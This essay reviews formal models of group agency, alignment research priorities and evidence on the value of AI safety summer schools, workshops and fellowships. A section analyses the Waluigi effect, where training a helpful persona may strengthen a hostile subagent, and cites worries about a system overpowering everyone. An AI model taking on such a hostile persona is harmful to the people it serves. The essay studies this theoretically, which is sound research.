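A reviewer of Kulveit's dialogue, who doubted that hierarchy was the right frame but agreed that the question of when a group is one agent needs an answer, proposed a small model. Let D be the decisions an agent can make, W the possible worlds and O the outcomes, and let G(d, w) give the probability of each outcome if the agent decides d in world w. The agent's decision d* shows intent if there is a belief ζ about the world, which may depend on the decision, and a utility function u such that d* is the only decision that maximises

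E[u(o)], with w drawn from ζ(d) and o from G(d, w).

For a group A, the model treats the members as one agent. The group's decision is the list of its members' decisions, and everyone else's decisions become part of the world:

D_A = product of D_i for i in A; W_A = W × product of D_i for i not in A.

Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both choose the toss. Each shows intent individually. For example, the first player might want to match the second, and believe that the second will play the opposite of any definite choice. Choosing heads or tails would then never produce a match, while tossing would produce one half the time. But the pair shows no collective intent. Two tosses produce each of the four outcomes equally often, so their expected utility is the average of the four outcomes' utilities, and some definite pair of choices is always at least as good.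 If both players choose heads, the pair does show collective intent, because a utility function can favour that outcome alone.

The formulas describe groups and individuals as the same type of thing, as required, since both have decisions, beliefs and utilities. But they are far too weak a test for superagents, because any definite pair of choices passes. Two strangers would count as one agent if one said heads and the other tails. The reviewer called the model extremely simplistic and thought a full theory would first need a better account of single agents.

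### Agents as probability distributions

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher, prefers the word "coalitional" to "hierarchical". A hierarchical theory could describe three levels with a different set of rules for each, whereas coalitions typically divide into smaller coalitions. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) develops a theory in which this holds exactly.

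An agent in their theory is a probability distribution over outcomes. As in active inference, it expects what it tries to bring about, and its behaviour is a random draw from the distribution. An outcome's value to the agent is the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to that outcome. They chose this measure because developers train language models to raise the log-probability of text.

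Agents combine by logarithmic pooling. If P_i is the distribution of agent i and w_i its weight, with the weights adding up to 1, the composite agent is

P(o) = P₁(o)^w₁ × … × P_n(o)^w_n / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This amounts to averaging the agents' utilities and turning the result back into probabilities. An agent gains by joining if its expected value is higher when outcomes follow P than when they follow its own distribution.

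In one example, Anna and Ben spend their evenings at home, at the cinema or at a football match. The numbers follow a method from the paper, and the weights are equal.

| Outcome | Anna | Ben | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 |
| Cinema | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Football | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.011 |

With equal weights, the pool multiplies the square roots of their probabilities. Home gets 0.899, and the cinema and football get √(0.1 × 0.001) = 0.01 each. Dividing by the sum, 0.919, gives the last column. Anna's expected value on her own is

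0.899 log 0.899 + 0.1 log 0.1 + 0.001 log 0.001 ≈ −0.33.

If the outcomes follow the pool, it is

0.978 log 0.899 + 0.011 log 0.1 + 0.011 log 0.001 ≈ −0.20.

She gains about 0.13, and so does Ben. Each nearly vetoes the other's hobby, which leaves more evenings for what both like best.

They would be worse off if they averaged their probabilities directly, which is like tossing a coin every evening to decide who chooses. Home would stay at 0.899, the cinema and football would get about 0.05 each, and Anna's expected value would fall to −0.56. Lee and colleagues prove that, for any number of agents and outcomes, such averaging can never make some agents better off without making another worse off. The average of different distributions is more spread out than the distributions themselves, which lowers a logarithmic score.

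Logarithmic pooling has the same limitation when there are only two outcomes. Let x₁ be Anna's probability of staying home and x the pool's. Her gain is then

(x − x₁) log(x₁/(1 − x₁)),

so she gains only if the pool moves further in the direction she already leans. But the pool always lies between the two agents. If Anna stays home 60% of the time and Ben 90%, the pool does so 79% of the time. Anna gains 0.08 and Ben loses 0.25. If one leans towards home and the other towards the cinema, both lose. With three or more outcomes, Lee and colleagues prove that any number of agents can all gain, although some sets of agents can't do so with any weights.

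They also ask what happens when someone divides a member of the group into smaller agents. If the smaller agents combine to form the original member and their weights add up to its weight, the group stays the same. But a member can gain from joining the group while one of its own parts loses. For example, a woman may be better off in a hard-working team even though the part of her that wants to sleep is worse off. If a composite agent can be divided into parts that all gain from joining, so can slightly different composites. Splitting an agent into near-copies of itself doesn't achieve this.

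The theorems are sound, but it is less clear what they show about real agents. Any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as a pool of any number of different subagents. Finding such a division in a language model is therefore no evidence that the model contains subagents. Lee and colleagues accept this, and say that the parts in their theory needn't correspond to a circuit or persona in a trained network.

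The gains are also odd, because Anna would do even better by staying home every evening, which would give her log 0.899, or about −0.11. She gains from Ben because she chooses at random, like the boundedly rational commuter with her bus and bicycle, and the pool makes her choices less random. An agent that always picked its favourite outcome could gain nothing from any partner. But people mostly form companies to achieve together what none of them could achieve alone, and the theory does not represent this.

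### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the Waluigi effect, named after the malicious counterpart of the Nintendo hero Luigi. After developers train a language model to be helpful, users sometimes find it easier to bring out a hostile persona. If training gives more weight to a benevolent part of the model, called Luigi, but the model's overall behaviour has to stay close to what it was, other parts must cancel Luigi's influence. Either parts that agree with Luigi lose weight, or parts that oppose him gain it. For the case where only one part opposes him and no other part loses weight, Lee and colleagues derive a minimum for how much weight the opposing part must gain.

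The result depends mainly on the requirement that behaviour hardly changes. Developers often penalise large departures from the original model, but they train it to change it somewhat, and a large enough change removes the need for a Waluigi. A further theorem implies that, for the same small change in the model, bringing out the hostile part and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. This relies on an approximation for small changes, and Lee and colleagues didn't test it on a trained model. They describe the analysis as a theoretical baseline, and it doesn't support a much stronger claim.

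The theory goes about halfway to meeting Kulveit's standards. It treats the whole and its parts as the same type of object, and the whole can have beliefs that none of its parts has. But in the main results a single distribution represents both what an agent expects and what it wants, so they can't describe an agent that expects a disaster and dreads it. The theory also lacks influence from the whole to its parts, so it can't yet describe a company that wants loyal employees. The Waluigi theorem comes closest to such influence, since a constraint on the whole shifts the balance among the parts, but the constraint comes from the developers and not from any goal of the whole.

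### Is this the right problem to work on?

The founding post describes alignment problems as arising at interfaces, the boundaries between systems with different goals, such as an AI system and its developers, the developers and their company, or the company and a government. ACS expected these problems to interact so strongly that nobody could solve one and leave the rest for later.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the interface between the developers and one AI system is far harder and more lethal than all the others, and different in kind. In his view, the skills needed to build a very capable system that doesn't kill everyone have almost nothing in common with those needed for politics or managing a laboratory. He wrote that nobody had a plan for the technical problem, so people were turning to something that looked easier and drawing diagrams to connect the two.

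A commenter from the ACS side attributed the disagreement to different expectations. Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps, after which one system could overpower everybody. ACS expected mostly gradual change, in which even the strongest system would be weaker than the rest of the world together. AI systems would then be widespread in politics and the economy by the decisive period, and people would have to align a whole ecosystem. Another commenter pointed out that this reply combined several assumptions that could be true or false separately. For instance, progress might be gradual without any system being both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to help with alignment research.

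A second reply, which depends less on forecasts, is that work on one AI system and its developers also lacks a clear goal, because nobody has specified what alignment with inconsistent people means. The woman with three career options would face this difficulty even if hers were the only AI system in the world. But this reply doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point about priorities. If developers can't reliably give a very capable system any goal, a better account of which goal to give it won't keep them safe.

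Kulveit's case is strongest for institutions. Companies and states depend largely on human thinking, which gives them a practical reason to treat people well. If AI systems gradually took over that thinking, institutions could keep pursuing their goals while people lost their bargaining power. He compares this to countries that live on oil or diamonds, which he expects to be less democratic on average because they depend less on their citizens. Filan mentioned Norway and Australia as exceptions, and Kulveit suggested that countries with good institutions before the wealth arrives may turn out differently. Making every AI system obey its own developers wouldn't remove this risk, since the developers may work for such an institution.

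### Work at ACS and teaching at the school

Few people work on these questions. *Aligning what?*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers work in an area that includes both Kulveit's and Ngo's work. Kulveit described hierarchical agency to Filan as a moonshot, and said in 2024 that ACS spent most of its time on two more tractable projects. These were the theory of interacting agents with bounded rationality, and experiments in which language models negotiate or combine their preferences, for example as buyer and seller of a car. Developers train assistants to be helpful and follow instructions, but a buyer's assistant shouldn't accept a deal just because the seller's assistant says nobody could refuse it. A small academic group can run these experiments because they need only ordinary access to the models.

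At the end of November 2024, Kulveit still said that hierarchical agency lacked a formal theory. ACS may have made progress since then, but the record of its formal results for 2025 and 2026 is too incomplete to tell.

It is also unclear when the school taught hierarchical agency. Demski's survey of embedded agency at the first edition included the related problem of subsystem alignment. Hierarchical agency would also fit under the themes on agency and complex systems in the 2024 to 2026 programmes, and Kulveit spoke in 2025, but the term does not appear in any of the published themes.

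## What do people learn from four days of lectures?

Over four days, participants in the first school heard about vases on conveyor belts, the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms and the cost of information. They took no exam, so the direct evidence of what they learned is what a few of them wrote afterwards. Researchers have studied other short courses, and lectures in general, much more carefully, but with different students and subjects.

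### What participants remembered

The participant who summarised the 2018 school said their memories of the talks were already fading after three days, and didn't know how much would last. They wrote up about 15 hours of talks partly to help themselves remember.

The participant's summary varies widely in detail. It clearly explains the conveyor belt problem and the properties that a good penalty should have. For bounded rationality, it includes the trade-off between the benefit of information and its cost, but skips the mathematics and refers readers to five pages of a paper. It covers Demski's survey of embedded agency in a single sentence. His other talk, on probability and value, confused several listeners, including the participant, and they asked him at the end what it meant. The summary presents the result as a challenge to agents that learn by Bayesian updating, but leaves out that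 the agents' choices stay the same.

The participant's summary seems to preserve a concrete case better than a derivation. But it doesn't reliably show what the participant remembered, because they may have used notes or slides, and Filan, one of the lecturers, gave feedback on it. Writing it was also a good way to learn, so someone who wrote nothing probably remembered less.

Rachum (2022), in *Research update*, described the third school, which was the first academic event he had attended in person. He was studying whether AI agents could learn to treat each other well. He thought that most work on alignment was speculation, though he didn't mean this as a criticism, because the disasters that researchers want to prevent haven't happened and so provide little data. He also left with an open question about whether developers should try to make an AI system moral by rewarding moral behaviour,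 or restrict its actions and shut it down when it did something bad. He suspected that neither would work as well as letting moral behaviour emerge among agents with selfish rewards.

He seems to have gained an outline of the field and an opinion on one of its questions, which is reasonable for four days. But the most specific change in his research came from his own talk. While preparing the slides, he reconsidered the games in which he planned to test his agents. In many existing games, players affect each other mainly through their surroundings. He decided to look for games in which each player's actions strongly and immediately affect the others, and planned an experiment with agents that try to move away from each other.

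Two accounts can show what a participant might learn, but not what most participants do learn. People who write about an event were probably more engaged than those who don't. The organisers don't seem to have published a feedback survey, and even a very favourable one wouldn't establish how much participants learned, because people are poor judges of their own learning.

### Short courses for doctoral students

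Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017), in *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*, explain why satisfaction can mislead. People generally learn more from lessons spread out over time, but concentrated teaching often feels more effective because learners confuse its intensity with its results. In one comparison they cite, two groups of first-year students took the same statistics course with the same materials and activities, one over six months and the other over eight weeks, which is still much less concentrated than four days. The six-month group did better on tests during the course and right after it.

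For their own study, Feldon and colleagues followed 294 students at 53 American universities who began doctorates in the life sciences in 2014. In the summer before or after their first year, 48 of them attended either a boot camp of two days to two weeks or a bridge programme of four to eight weeks. Each student gave the researchers a research report or proposal they had written alone, once before the doctorate and again near the end of each of the first two years. Two biologists scored every text without knowing who had written it, on skills such as framing a testable hypothesis, designing an experiment and recognising a study's limitations. The students also answered surveys about their confidence, supervisors and sense of belonging, and the researchers checked their publications.

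Across 115 comparisons, students who had attended a short course did no better than those who hadn't. Two or four differences, depending on which background characteristics the researchers allowed for, were statistically significant at the 5% level, and all of them favoured the students who hadn't attended. But chance alone should produce about six such differences in 115 comparisons, and none remained significant after a correction for this, so the courses probably did no harm either.

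A study of this size can easily miss a small benefit. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that a single comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.44 standard deviations (the usual measure of how much scores vary), but only about a 24% chance of detecting one of 0.2. If attending had raised every result by a quarter of a standard deviation, though, attenders should have done clearly better in about a third of the comparisons, and they did so in none. The study is therefore fairly good evidence against a broad benefit, but weak evidence against a benefit in one or two skills.

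Word (2017), in *When Do Workshops Work?*, replied for the Carpentries, which teaches researchers programming and data skills in short workshops. She agreed that spaced teaching is better where possible, but objected that Feldon and colleagues had treated courses with different aims as one. Suppose a quarter of the 48 students took writing courses that raised their writing scores by 0.8 standard deviations, an excellent result. The average gain for all 48 would be only 0.2, and a single comparison would fail to detect it about three times in four.

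This criticism is fair, but the real courses overlapped more than in this example. Of the 48 students, 26 had worked on data analysis, 23 on programming, 22 on experimental design and 21 on academic writing. Feldon and colleagues found no sign of a benefit in any of these skills.

Word's other main objection is that doctoral students go on to study the same subjects in ordinary courses, so any head start from a boot camp may disappear within a year as the other students catch up. Feldon and colleagues cite a similar pattern in eight Texan programmes for people about to start college. Participants were slightly more likely to pass mathematics and writing courses in their first semester, but the advantage was no longer detectable after two years. Another problem is that some of the doctoral students attended a short course only after their first year, so most of their first-year results came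 too early to show any effect.

Few participants in the Prague school can expect their universities to offer a course on side effects or embedded agency. Their fellow students are therefore unlikely to catch up with what the participants learned in July, but the participants also have no teacher at home to make them use it before they forget it.

The Carpentries' own results are more encouraging. In a follow-up survey of 530 people, 77% said they were more confident with the tools than before their workshop, and 54% said the workshop had led them to make their analyses more reproducible. Word defends self-reports for outcomes such as confidence and work habits, which people can observe in themselves. But the survey had no comparison group, and researchers often sign up for a programming workshop when they are about to need programming, so many of them would have become more confident anyway.

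These workshops also differ from a series of lectures. The instructors teach only a few skills that people can use immediately. Participants type along with the instructor and put up a coloured sticky note to call a helper when they are stuck.

*Doctoral writing workshops* has a stronger design. The researchers randomly assigned doctoral students to a writing workshop or a waiting list, so a selection effect is unlikely to explain the results. The workshop took 30 hours, about twice as long as the talks at the first school, but was spread over five weeks. Students who took it found writing easier, enjoyed it more and produced more new writing about their research than those on the waiting list. The effects lasted at least another five weeks in a group that the students ran themselves. It is hard to tell whether the students gained from the practice, the spacing or both.

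A spaced course teaches more per hour only to people who keep attending, and some drop out. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reviews a course that BlueDot Impact ran from June to October. Only 67% of participants attended the eighth session, and half completed a project. BlueDot rated 56% of the submitted projects as high quality, so roughly 28% of participants finished with a high-quality project. The school probably loses far fewer people, because they have travelled to Prague and have little else to do there for four days.

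### Listening and taking part

Much of the evidence on lectures comes from undergraduate courses. *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (Freeman, Eddy and colleagues, 2014) combined 225 studies that compared lecturing with active learning. It defined lecturing as the teacher explaining material continuously while students take notes and occasionally ask a question. In active learning, students do something with the material during class, such as solving a problem in a group or voting on an answer.

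Active learning raised scores on exams and similar tests by 0.47 standard deviations on average. That gain would move the median student in a lecture class up to about the 68th percentile of that class. The average failure rate was 33.8% with lectures and 21.8% with active learning.

The result on test scores is robust. In the 16 experiments with the strictest controls, most of which assigned students at random, the average gain was 0.51, about the same as in the other experiments. The gain was also similar whether or not the same instructor taught both versions of a course. Gains were largest in classes of up to 50 students, but classes of more than 110 also benefited, which matters for a school that planned for 150 participants in 2022. However, the instructors who used active learning had volunteered, and less willing ones might not get the same results.

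Freeman and colleagues compared two ways of teaching, so their study doesn't show how much students learn from lectures compared with no teaching. About two thirds of the students in lecture courses passed, so lectures didn't prevent them from learning. But these students also had homework, and an upcoming exam gave them a reason to review their notes. Participants in Prague have neither, so they may depend more on what they understand during the lectures.

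The gains were also larger on concept inventories than on instructors' own exams. Concept inventories test whether students understand the basic ideas of a subject, and often whether they still hold a common misconception. The organisers say they want to teach approaches and frameworks, and this kind of understanding is closer to that aim than the ability to do standard calculations. This is a reason to think active learning would suit the school.

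The school already sets aside time for workshops and discussions as well as lectures. These probably help more if participants use them to work on the ideas in the lectures. Someone who got lost in a talk on decision theory wouldn't understand it much better after a workshop on an unrelated subject.

Lecturers could also change the talks without giving up much time. In some of the studies, students spent only 10–15% of class time answering questions, which would be 1.5 to 2.25 hours out of 15 hours of talks. After explaining the inaction baseline, for example, a lecturer could give pairs of participants three minutes to work out what the agent will do with the vase it has rescued. Demski could have asked his audience halfway through whether the traveller's choice of path was evidence about her world, and found out then that people were confused. Freeman and colleagues had too little data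 to tell whether a small amount of activity works as well as a large amount, so the size of the gain is hard to predict.

### Frameworks and skills

In the study by Feldon and colleagues, biologists scored students' written arguments on how well the students used earlier research, framed hypotheses and considered other interpretations of their data. A good framework should improve these skills too. This weakens one possible defense of the school, that the study tested the wrong thing because the school teaches ways of thinking and not laboratory skills.

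A better defence is that some ideas are useful after one hearing. In a mailing-list discussion of the study, *Response to "Null effects of bootcamps ..." paper* (2017), the bioinformatics lecturer David Martin noted its very small numbers and distinguished having a skill from knowing that one can develop it. Developing a skill takes time and practice, but one lecture may be enough to learn that it can be developed. An engineer who has heard about the conveyor belt may become suspicious when a coding agent restores a bug, even if she couldn't write down the formula for relative reachability. She would have to study the formula for much longer to prove that it removes the incentive or to adapt it to a new problem.

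Neither study tested this kind of benefit directly. A participant who recognises a problem two years later might score no differently on a test of research skills, and might not remember where the idea came from. The benefit is plausible but hard to confirm, and some lectures may not produce it.

What people learn also depends on what they already know. Feldon and colleagues cite evidence that doctoral students make little progress in experimental design and data analysis until they can use the literature and produce testable hypotheses, so teaching the advanced skills too early may achieve little. The school's organisers ask for a background in machine learning, which should help with lectures on training language models but doesn't prepare people for the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms. A physicist may find the free-energy formula easier than a programmer does. In such a mixed audience, some people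 will already know the material in a lecture that others can't follow.

Participants choose to come, and the effect of this on the comparison is less obvious. Motivated people probably learn more from a lecture than students who need the credit, and are more likely to read the paper afterwards. But they are also more likely to have read it anyway. They may therefore know more at the end of the summer, but less of it because of the school.

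### What recordings change

For the more mathematical lectures, watching a recording from the school's archive may be better than attending in person. A viewer can pause at a line of algebra, try the next step on paper, and go back to a definition she has forgotten. She can also avoid the main disadvantage of concentrated teaching by spreading the lectures out. At one hour a week, 15 hours of talks would take about three and a half months.

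Few people may do this. A third of the people on BlueDot's course were missing by the eighth session, even though they had scheduled sessions and other participants expecting them. Someone watching alone has nobody to notice if she stops. View counts would be little help in measuring this, since a person who leaves after two minutes can count as much as one who takes notes to the end.

A recording also has all the limitations of a lecture, and viewers can't ask the speaker what he meant, as listeners puzzled by Demski's talk could. Someone watching at home also has nobody to discuss it with, and Jones found that people on BlueDot's course valued discussion as well as the curriculum's overview of the field. For people who wouldn't finish the recordings on their own, four days without other demands on their attention may be worth at least as much as the questions and discussion.

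Participants who get lost in a live talk can also watch a recording of it a month later, which adds some of the spacing that the school lacks. The organisers could ask everyone to watch an introductory lecture from the archive before arriving. The lecturer could then start with a problem and use the hour to find out who can solve it.

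## Can meeting researchers for a few days change a career?

Recordings can replace some of the lectures, but not the chance to meet other researchers. A short event could therefore matter even to participants who learn little from the talks. They may find someone to work with, hear of a job from a person who will recommend them for it, or decide whether alignment research suits them. The best evidence on such meetings comes from medicine, political science and economics, where researchers have used lotteries and a hurricane to estimate what would have happened if people had not met. The evidence from AI safety is mainly surveys and personal accounts.

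### Finding someone to work with

In 2012 Harvard Medical School offered up to $800,000 in grants for new uses of medical imaging. At least one member of each team had to attend one of three identical evening events. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) turned these events into an experiment, described in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. They randomly assigned 402 people to rooms of about 30 to 40. For 45 minutes half the people in each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the others walked round and talked to them, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the participants' posters and contact details, so people in different rooms missed little except the chance to talk to each other.

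The researchers then looked at every pair of people who had attended on the same evening. Of about 6,700 pairs who had shared a room, 19 (0.28%) applied for a grant together, compared with 33 (0.16%) of about 20,000 pairs in different rooms. Sharing a room raised the chance of a joint application by about 75%. This estimate is imprecise, with a reported range of 4% to 112%, and in the simplest analysis it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The increase is also small in absolute terms. About 11 of the 19 pairs would probably have applied together anyway, so the evenings produced roughly eight extra partnerships among 402 people.

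Sharing a room seems to have helped pairs from the same clinical area, such as two cancer researchers, but made no detectable difference for pairs from different areas. This is discouraging for a school whose organisers have invited biologists, economists and physicists to meet alignment researchers. Those participants may enjoy the conversations without going on to work together.

If the same increase applied to all 11,175 possible pairs in a school of 150 people, it would add about 13 partnerships. The real number could be higher, because four days allow much more conversation than 90 minutes, or lower, because the Harvard researchers all worked in one university's system and could apply within weeks for a grant that required a partner. Boudreau and colleagues didn't follow the teams long enough to see whether they published anything. Reviewers scored applications from same-room pairs about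 the same as the others.

A cancelled conference provides evidence on how meeting in person affects publications. The American Political Science Association called off its 2012 annual meeting less than 48 hours before the start because Hurricane Isaac was approaching New Orleans. In *Lost in the Storm* (2018), Campos, Leon and McQuillin used the published programme to identify who would have been there. They compared the change from earlier years in how many participants later wrote papers together with the change at a similar conference that went ahead. The cancellation reduced a participant's chance of later co-authoring with another participant by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. The reduction was clear only for co-authors at different institutions, presumably because colleagues in the same department meet anyway.

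However, the cancellation had no detectable effect on how many papers people published. There were hints that participants who missed the meeting wrote with other people instead. Partnerships from the conferences that took place led to articles in journals ranked about five places higher on average. A meeting may therefore improve the match between co-authors without making them much more productive. Participants in Prague could benefit more than established political scientists, since a student at a university where nobody works on alignment has few other places to look for a co-author.

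### Comments on one's own work

A conference can also improve the work people bring to it. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, de Leon and McQuillin (2018) followed the papers from the cancelled meeting. Within four years, 14.5% of them had been cited at least once. The researchers estimated that this share would have been about 5.7 percentage points higher if the meeting had taken place. The evidence was clearest for authors with little or moderate experience, whose papers seem to have suffered more from missing the improvements that come from presenting than from missing the publicity. With so little notice, most authors had presumably already prepared their talks. Rachum, by contrast, changed his experiment while preparing his slides at the 2022 school, but he too gained from having work of his own to present.

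The strongest evidence that a short event can affect a career comes from a two-day mentoring workshop for women who were assistant professors of economics. It had more suitable applicants than places, so from 2004 to 2014 the organisers chose among them by lot within each research area. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) compared the careers of 365 applicants in 2018, four to fourteen years after the draw. Of the 163 women who lost the draw, 28 got into a later workshop, and the analysis corrects for this by using the original draw.

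| Outcome | Average for all applicants | Estimated effect of the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured or tenure-track job | 74% | +11 points |
| Tenure at a top-50 institution | 13% | +9 points |
| Tenure outside the top 200 | 19% | −12 points |
| Tenure anywhere | 55% | −5 points (not significant) |
| Publications before tenure | 7.3 | +1.6 |

The workshop kept more women in academic careers and helped some get tenure (a permanent academic post) at stronger institutions, but it didn't detectably change how many had tenure overall. The effects are uncertain even with random assignment, and for tenure at a top-50 institution the published standard error implies a range of about 1 to 17 percentage points. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) reported three extra publications after five years for the first group of participants, almost twice the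 later figure for all groups, though the two measures aren't quite the same.

These effects are surprising for a two-day workshop, but Ginther and colleagues think the relationships formed there lasted much longer. They know of many participants who stayed in touch for years and asked one another for advice. Ginther and Na report in *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?* that participants had three more co-authors before tenure than women who lost the draw. Extra publications and grants account for only about a third of the effect on tenure at top-50 institutions, so less tangible help, such as knowing how tenure committees decide, may explain some of the rest.

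The workshop differed from a lecture school in ways that probably matter. Its participants already had doctorates and research jobs. Each circulated a paper or grant proposal in advance, and a group of four or five women in the same area discussed it for about an hour with one or two senior economists. The panels covered publishing, grants and tenure, which all of the participants would soon have to deal with. A student in a large lecture on decision theory gets no comments on her own research, and may not have started any.

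The Prague organisers could copy this format, but it would take a lot of the lecturers' time. A school of 150 people would need 30 groups of five, each meeting for five hours. If the ten speakers confirmed for 2025 split the groups evenly, each would spend 15 hours on them, about as long as all the talks at the first school combined. Offering the groups only to participants who bring a project would be more realistic.

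*My First AI Safety Workshop*, an account of a London event organised by the non-profit FAR.AI, describes what such a participant can gain. The writer had moved into AI safety from physics and industry. A researcher who had thought about the same problem for longer criticised the writer's project as if reviewing a paper, and another suggested a collaboration over coffee. But the writer was already on a fellowship, and the collaboration was still only a suggestion.

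### What people in AI safety say influenced them

The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has twice surveyed people who work on global catastrophic risks, or seem likely to, about what shaped their careers. Its account of the 2020 survey shows that the answers depend on how the question is asked. Respondents first listed anything since their teens that had increased the good they expected to do, then picked the four most important items. Only about 38% of the 867 items they picked were particular people, organisations, writings or places for discussion. Others were as general as medical school or an altruistic outlook. Respondents then chose the three influences that had helped them most from a list of 34. Organisations received about ten percentage points more of the credit when respondents chose from the list than when they answered the open question.

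*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports results from the 2023 survey. Asya, who wrote the post, makes grants at Coefficient Giving for programmes that bring people into the field. Of 329 respondents, 60% named a programme or organisation that her team was funding among their top four influences. A quarter named a university group, 20% named the careers service 80,000 Hours, and 12% named the conferences EA Global and EAGx. These conferences are short, so at least some people in the field believe that a few days made a large difference to them.

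These figures are hard to interpret. Coefficient Giving found some of the respondents through the programmes it wanted to assess, and people may have been readier to credit a programme when its funder was asking. The surveys also covered people who had entered the field or seemed likely to, so someone who lost interest after a conference and chose another career would probably not have received the questionnaire. Asya acknowledges the problems with the sample and advises against treating the results as current, since they mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022.

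The Prague school isn't in the published table, where the least common entries have five mentions each. Its absence is weak evidence about its value, because the school ran only once between 2020 and 2022, in August 2022, and few of the 329 respondents can have attended. University groups meet every week in many cities, so respondents will mention them more often even if a single meeting has much less effect than a summer school.

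### Jobs and recommendations

Asya also asked people whose work she considers valuable how they came to do it, and in some of their stories a single meeting was decisive. Max Nadeau, who now works at Coefficient Giving, went to a small retreat in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2022. Another participant offered him a job as a teaching assistant on a machine learning course run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and gave him three weeks to learn the material. He had planned to stay in the area for three days but stayed for six weeks. The job led to an internship, where he got to know the person who later offered him a permanent job. He calls the retreat "extremely random" and says it greatly accelerated his career.

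Adam Kaufman thinks he probably owes his job at Redwood to a conversation with Redwood's Buck Shlegeris in a hot tub at a student retreat. Kaufman then applied for a mentored fellowship at Redwood. But he had already joined a reading group at Harvard and made most of his close friends in it. Without the retreat, he might have met Shlegeris a few months later or applied for the fellowship anyway.

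These were small retreats, where it is easier to make an impression than at a school with 150 people. A lecturer who has answered one question from a student can tell her about a fellowship but can hardly recommend her for it. Small workshops give her a better chance of a recommendation, because the lecturer can see how she thinks.

It is easier to tell people about openings than to get them recommendations, and people often don't know what exists. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a former employee of AI Safety Support recalled that many respondents to its survey had wanted help that was already available. The employee couldn't remember the exact share but put it between 20% and 70%. *What I learned at the AI Safety Europe Retreat*, a participant's notes, gives advice on hackathons, fellowships and the very competitive job market. It also recommends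 an online database of training programmes, which anyone can use without going to a retreat.

Contacts may also change who gets a job without changing how many people have one. The political scientists' cancelled meeting would have included first-round job interviews, yet the share of candidates who found academic posts that season was the same as in the seasons before and after. Universities had roughly the same posts to fill either way. Campos and colleagues note that candidates and posts could still have been matched less well, or that candidates who were due to speak at the meeting could have done worse than others. If a participant in the Prague school gets a laboratory's only vacancy through a lecturer, another candidate misses out. The field gains if she is better at the work than the other candidate, or if the laboratory creates the post because its staff have met her.

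### Deciding whether the work fits

Asya speculates that in-person events, especially among people at a similar stage, make participants seriously consider changing careers after following the subject online in a detached way. This fits the experience of Aric Floyd, who attended an expensive workshop on AI risk in 2022. He came away "pretty bought in" on doing something about the problem, but less convinced that theoretical alignment research was the way to do it. He now presents videos about AI.

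It is less clear that a few days can show people whether they would be good at research. Rachel Weinberg took a semester off to study AI safety before deciding she wasn't interested in research, and later founded a conference. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, did three internships in about a year, which gave him a much more concrete sense of the career. Participants at the school can find out whether they like the questions and the people, but there is no substantial time for research, so they can't find out whether they would enjoy months of failed experiments.

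A decision to leave the field can also be a good result. If a student realises in Prague that she would rather work on batteries, she may save herself years, and a fellowship place goes to somebody who wants it more. She would still count as a failure if the school were judged by how many former participants now work on alignment.

### Former participants in the Prague school

The organisers told applicants in *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* that the school would be a great place to connect with other alignment researchers. The results of those connections are harder to establish. Rachum described a change to his experiments, not his career. A student who met Kulveit at the school and later wrote a dissertation at ACS would be a more direct example, which is plausible because the group offers supervision. But she might have chosen the school because she already wanted to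 join ACS.

The overlap in participants between the 2018 school and that year's AI Safety Camp raises the same problem. Most people who attended both had probably applied to the camp before the school began, so the overlap is weak evidence that the school led them into research. The camp's seven weeks of online study had to finish before its October meeting, so they must have begun around the middle of August, less than two weeks after the school ended.

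People who enter the field also tend to attend several programmes. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, a page about its research fellows, says that Chris Leong had completed two training programmes and the Cooperative AI Summer School, which is separate from the Prague school. He had also helped to teach other courses and led a project at AI Safety Camp. He was already a long-standing member of the field, and crediting his fellowship to any one of these activities would be arbitrary.

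The field has also grown quickly, from a few dozen people working full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. Many people who attended the first school would have had far more chances to join the field in the following years even without attending. Suppose that 40 of 150 participants work on alignment three years after a school, and that 35 of them would have done so anyway. The school's counterfactual effect, the difference it made, is then five careers. All 40 could still sincerely describe the school as important to them, so we couldn't tell from their accounts which five needed it.

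## What does a mentored fellowship add?

In a mentored fellowship, a participant spends weeks or months on a research project under an experienced researcher. The mentor helps choose the research question, hears regularly about problems, and can later tell an employer how the participant works. The AI safety programmes MATS, PIBBSS and AI Safety Camp offer versions of this. Many of their former participants now work in the field and give the programme some of the credit, but the surveys and retrospectives that report this have no comparison group.

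### From application to result

A fellowship usually begins when a mentor chooses someone to work with. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers (MATS, 2026). A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short, a round of scoring eliminated more, and mentors then ranked the people who wanted to join their projects. Mentors often interview applicants or set them a test task. MATS makes the final matches by combining the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own.

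Fellows and mentors then settle on a question. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, some mentors assign a direction and let the fellow decide how to pursue it. In one large group of mentors, dozens of researchers present projects at the start. Fellows then have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences, which is enough time to discover that an attractive idea needs data nobody has.

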